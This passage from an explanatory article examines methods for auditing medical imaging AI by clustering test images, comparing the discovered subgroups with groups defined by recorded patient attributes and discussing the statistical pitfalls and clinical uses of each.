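| A11 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The two piles have almost the same range of accuracy as the 15 discovered groups. AUROC is lower in each pile than the overall 0.86 because the easiest pairs, a diseased image with a high score and a healthy one with a low score, are split between the two piles. A group of images with similar scores, such as A5, can therefore be expected to have a low AUROC even if the model has no particular weakness there.

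This doesn't prove that A5 is only a set of flagged images, since it contains just some of them and the software also used their appearance. But the team found no recorded attribute that explains the group and reports that its high scores persist after accounting for all of those attributes.

Without A5, accuracy in the discovered groups ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, a spread of 16 points, compared with 15 for the recorded groups. AUROC ranges from 0.77 to 0.89 in the discovered groups and from 0.82 to 0.91 in the recorded groups. The paper reports that A5 was the only group of either kind with a significant difference in AUROC, but its AUROC figures for age are 0.88 and 0.83, each with a margin of error of about 0.01. A difference that large should easily be significant, so the paper may understate the differences found using recorded attributes.

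Even without A5, sensitivity varies far more among the discovered groups, from 0.10 to 0.77. The same mechanism can explain much of this variation, because sensitivity has to be low in any group made up mostly of images the model cleared.

Discovery compares more favorably when the recorded groups are limited to age and sex, as in many audits. Accuracy in those groups ranges only from 0.84 to 0.91. A9 and A10 fall well below that, and their links to devices and pacemakers give an investigator a starting point. But the AUROC in A10 is 0.87, slightly above the overall figure. The model ranks those images as well as any others but gives them scores that are too high, so a different threshold might correct most of the errors.

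The skin group with 5% accuracy is a more extreme case of the same thing. It contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones. At 5% accuracy, the model was right on about 37 of the 738, so it must have flagged at least 680 benign lesions as malignant. The group therefore consists mostly of false alarms and makes up about 1% of the 68,496 test images. The 5% figure does not show whether the model missed any of the 17 cancers, and it may have caught them all.

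The way the data were collected and labelled makes this group still harder to interpret. Seven skin clinics collected more than 400,000 lesion images from just over 1,000 patients (Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024, *The SLICE-3D dataset*). That averages nearly 400 lesions per patient, so a group of 738 could come from a handful of people with similar skin. The clinics also assumed that a lesion was benign if doctors saw no reason to biopsy it, so a few of the apparent false alarms could be untested cancers.

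Increasing γ, the weight on the predictions, also widened the gaps in the March 2025 study. The team chose a γ of 10 for the X-rays and 50 for the skin images, just below the values at which the groups began to lose their common features. The gap at a γ close to zero, where only appearance matters, would be fairer to compare with the gap by sex or age.

### More groups, wider gaps

The team compared the two kinds of groups by their performance gaps, the best group's result minus the worst group's. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this measure tends to exaggerate differences between groups, because each group's result includes some chance error and the calculation picks out the two most extreme results. In their simulations, they divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups. The exaggeration grew with the number of groups, for this and every other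 common measure they tried.

Engineers who monitor factory production have long used tables showing how the gap between the highest and lowest results grows by chance as the number of groups increases. If every group truly performs alike and each result has a standard error of s, the average gap is 1.128s for two groups and 3.472s for 15, according to the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*. Dividing the same patients into more groups also increases s, because each group is smaller.

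If the model performed equally well on every kind of image in the October test set, two groups of equal size would still differ in accuracy by about 0.4 points on average by chance, and the best and worst of 15 groups would differ by about 3 points. For sensitivity, which depends only on the images with enlarged hearts, the gaps would be about 1.4 and 12 points. An auditor would therefore usually find a larger gap across 15 clusters than between the sexes, even if neither grouping were related to the model's performance.

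This objection applies most directly to the March 2025 study, where the team calculated the gap separately for each attribute. Sex gives only two groups, but the software always produced 15. The October study has similar numbers of recorded and discovered groups (17 and 15), although the discovered groups are smaller and their results less precise.

Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of the results instead and correcting it for chance:

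corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

Applying this to the October accuracies gives a standard deviation of about 8.3 points across the discovered groups and 3.7 across the recorded ones. Without A5, the first figure falls to 5.0, which is still about a third higher than the second. The comparison is rough because the recorded groups overlap, but it suggests that chance explains little of the difference in accuracy and that A5 explains much more.

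True differences between groups can also be larger when the groups are finer, because a large group averages over many kinds of patient. Neither study combined recorded attributes, such as age band, sex, view and projection, into about 15 groups to compare with the clusters, which would have been a fairer test.

The March 2025 study also favoured discovery in how it charted its results. In its charts of recorded groups, the team gave each image the average accuracy of all the groups it belonged to. With the October figures, an image of a man over 60 would get 0.86, the average of 0.88 and 0.84. Averaging over many attributes pulls every image's figure towards the middle and hides the worst groups. The team averaged the discovered results too, but over repeated runs of the same program, which narrows the range only if the runs disagree. However, the charts also show the separate results in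 grey.

### The authors' defence and the reviewers' objections

The team removed the correct diagnosis from Domino's formula so the software couldn't simply group the model's errors together. They fitted the clusters on one set of images and measured performance on another, to guard against groups that did badly only by chance. In the October study, they applied a Bonferroni correction to their significance tests. In 2025, they reported that the results were consistent across datasets, settings and random seeds (the arbitrary starting points of each run).

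These are good reasons to think the gaps are not due to chance. They don't resolve the objection about predictions, because the software assigns each test image to a group partly by the model's prediction for that image, and sorting by prediction would also give consistent results from one run to the next.

The team argues that differences in prevalence can't account for the gaps, since sensitivity, specificity and AUROC vary as well. These three measures do vary, but they also vary between flagged and cleared images, so the argument doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

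MICCAI, the medical imaging conference that accepted the 2025 study by Bissoto and colleagues, publishes its reviews, and all three reviewers favoured acceptance. One asked how many images each group contained, since a very small group might not matter. Another objected that the team had not tested whether the gaps were significantly larger than those between known groups. This reviewer also pointed out that fairness researchers already used the best-minus-worst measure, which the paper had presented as new. The third doubted the method's practical value because a developer can't easily collect more examples of a group defined by complex image features. None mentioned the use of the model's own predictions.

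In reply, the team promised to add group sizes and a discussion of practical use, but left the statistical tests for later work. The October study includes the group sizes and the tests, as well as a small retraining experiment on a group of images with many pacemakers. However, its tests compare each group with all the other images rather than comparing the gaps for discovered groups with those for recorded groups, so the reviewer's original question is still unanswered.

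### Other comparisons

Software can also form groups without using the predictions. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, did this at AZmed, a company that makes software for reading X-rays. They measured the strength of the patterns in each X-ray at different scales, from broad shading to fine grain, and grouped images whose strength profiles had a similar shape. A profile could reflect the scanner, the image's sharpness or how a hospital processed it.

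Models trained on CheXpert were tested on images from CheXpert and three other collections. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH images, AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86 for every group defined by age, sex or projection, but 0.645 for the worst discovered group.

That group does not seem to be a coherent kind of image, though. Its AUROC matches that of a leftover group the researchers made by merging every cluster of fewer than 10 images. These images may have little in common except unusual profiles. Across nine combinations of disease and hospital, performance on the leftover group was worse than average in seven and better in two. The example with an AUROC of 0.645 had one of the three largest drops.

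Halimi and colleagues also ran a control that neither Bissoto study reports. They divided the images at random into groups with the same sizes and the same mix of diseased and healthy images as their clusters. AUROC varied more across the real clusters than across the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much, for all three diseases and for every number of clusters from 2 to 10. This is the study's more convincing result, and it is good evidence that the profiles are related to performance. However, the random groups still had at least about half the spread of the real clusters, so chance alone can produce much of the variation.

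Li and colleagues, who developed the attribute-estimating program CAPRA, also compared recorded groups with clusters formed from the images alone.

| Images | Gap between recorded groups | Gap between image clusters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 4.9 points | 38.6 points | 37.6% |
| Skin images | 33.4 points | 51.0 points | 29.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 6.3 points | 81.3 points | 72.2% |

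The clusters again have larger gaps. Li and colleagues treat this as a fault, whereas Bissoto and colleagues treat a larger gap as a sign that the software has exposed more. Li and colleagues also describe groups without a clear meaning as "clinically opaque". The size of a gap doesn't show which reading is right. A gap of 81.3 points means that the worst X-ray group scored below 19% on a yes-or-no question, where guessing would get about half right. A result that bad is more likely to come from a very small or lopsided group than from a common type of patient.

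### What discovery misses

Clustering can miss a gap that an audit by recorded attributes finds. In the October study, the model's sensitivity differed by 17 points between Black and white patients, but none of the 15 groups found by clustering had a distinctive share of Black patients. The only race or ethnicity associated with any group was Pacific Islander, in A10.

The recorded attributes did not explain the results for other groups. The model caught only 22% of the enlarged hearts in A6, which had no strong link to any recorded attribute. Groups A1 and A13 both consisted of side views and had similar profiles, but accuracy differed by six points. A4 and A14 both contained many devices, but sensitivity differed by 24 points. That 24-point difference may be partly due to chance, because the figure for A4 has a margin of error of 18 points and the pair is one of 105 that 15 groups can form.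 An expert could look through such groups for a common feature, but there may not be one. Johnson and colleagues asked students to describe groups of photographs and warned them that a group might not be coherent.

Even the descriptions the team could give are loose. They kept an attribute if its share in the group differed enough from its share among the other patients, by a standard measure called Cohen's h. If 59% of the other patients were men, a group that was about 73% men could be labeled "males". A doctor who read the label might think the model had a problem with men in general.

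The groups also depend on the embedding. The team ran the October analysis with both CLIP, a network trained on general images and captions, and BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text. With CLIP, they found the group of men with a high BMI, in which the model caught 10% of enlarged hearts. With BiomedCLIP, they found no group linked to BMI but found one of older patients, in which the model caught 17%. BiomedCLIP also produced four groups associated with lung diseases, while CLIP produced none. The team suggests that BiomedCLIP's training text mentioned age more often than BMI.

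One of the 2025 reviewers had anticipated this problem, noting that two embeddings could give equally large gaps without finding the same groups. Two groups did appear in both versions. One had a high proportion of pacemakers, and the other consisted almost entirely of positive predictions, with an accuracy of 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.67 both times. Because the two runs used the same predictions but different embeddings, this is further evidence that the second group came mainly from the predictions.

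Experiments with planted failures show a similar dependence. Liu and colleagues, who added reports and metadata to Domino, deliberately mislabeled some frontal X-rays and reported the cluster that best matched the affected group in each run. With reports and metadata together, an average of 74% of the ten most typical images in that cluster belonged to the affected group, compared with 36% for metadata alone. More than half of the metadata-only runs produced no usable group. All versions improved when the affected group made up 30% of the test set instead of 20%, so a rare failure may be especially hard to find.

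### Choosing between the methods

The table compares recorded attributes and discovered clusters with the third option, asking an expert to label the test images.

| | Recorded attributes | Expert labels | Discovered clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low if the records are complete | High, because experts must examine the images | Low to run, but experts must interpret the groups |
| Data needed, besides predictions and diagnoses | Age, sex and other records | Images | Images and an embedding model |
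| Fixed before the test | Yes | Yes for a planned list, no for a review of errors | The method can be, and so can clusters fitted on other data |
| Comparable between products | Yes, on the same patients | Yes, if everyone uses the same list | Not if the clusters use each product's predictions |
| Interpretable | Usually, though the cause may lie elsewhere | Yes | Sometimes |
| Able to find the unforeseen | Rarely | Yes, if an expert can see it | Yes, if the embedding captures it |

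A hospital choosing between two products can test both on the same patients and compare their sensitivity in women over 75, but it can't compare their worst clusters this way, because each product's predictions would produce different groups. It could instead cluster the test images once, by appearance alone, and measure every product on those clusters. This would also remove the artificial gaps that come from sorting by prediction, though it might miss failures that are visible only in how the model responds.

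A company could also define its clusters before the final test, which would suit the FDA's preference for analysis plans written in advance. It would have to choose the embedding, the number of clusters and γ, then fit the clusters on separate data, as Bissoto and colleagues did. It still would not know beforehand what most of the groups represented.

### Using both

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* recommends adding discovered groups to the usual table of results by age, sex and race. Developers would then work with doctors to investigate the groups on which the model performs worst, and the remedy would depend on the cause. If the group differs in something related to the disease, such as age or BMI, developers might adjust the model's scores for that group. If the cause is a distorting projection, the hospital could take another image. If the model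 relies on a shortcut such as a pacemaker, developers could retrain it.

When nobody can explain a group, the team proposes that the software defer that group's cases to a specialist. For example, they say doctors should themselves assess the men with a high BMI and the older patients, because the model detects so few of the enlarged hearts in those groups.

The low sensitivity applies to the particular images in the clusters, not to everyone who fits a cluster's description. Sensitivity was 45% for all patients over 60 and 47% for patients with a BMI above 40, compared with 47% overall. The software would therefore have to defer patients by cluster rather than by age or weight.

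Low sensitivity is also a poor guide to which cases to defer. To decide that, a hospital needs to know how many of the patients the model clears actually have an enlarged heart. The published figures imply roughly 9 in 100 across the whole test set, 8 in 100 in the high-BMI group and 11 in 100 in the older group. Rereading cleared images from the high-BMI group would therefore find no more missed cases than rereading cleared images at random. In A9, the group of women with support devices, the figure is about 14 in 100, so rereading would find more missed cases there, even though the model's sensitivity in that group is above average.

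Deferral makes little difference in A5. The model flags nearly everyone in it, and a doctor would presumably check those patients anyway.

The team also suggests using the clusters after a product goes on sale, when European rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring it. The software would assign each new patient to an existing cluster and raise an alert if the model had done badly on that cluster in validation. The doctor would see the cluster's profile and decide whether to rely on the result, and the manufacturer would investigate whether repeated alerts pointed to a wider problem.

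The alerts would be only as reliable as the validation results behind them, which may not hold at other hospitals. When Halimi and colleagues tested their models on images from the hospital that supplied the training data, performance did not drop markedly on X-rays with unusual profiles, but at other hospitals it often did. A manufacturer would therefore need confirmed diagnoses from each new hospital to check whether the clusters that looked safe in validation were still safe there.
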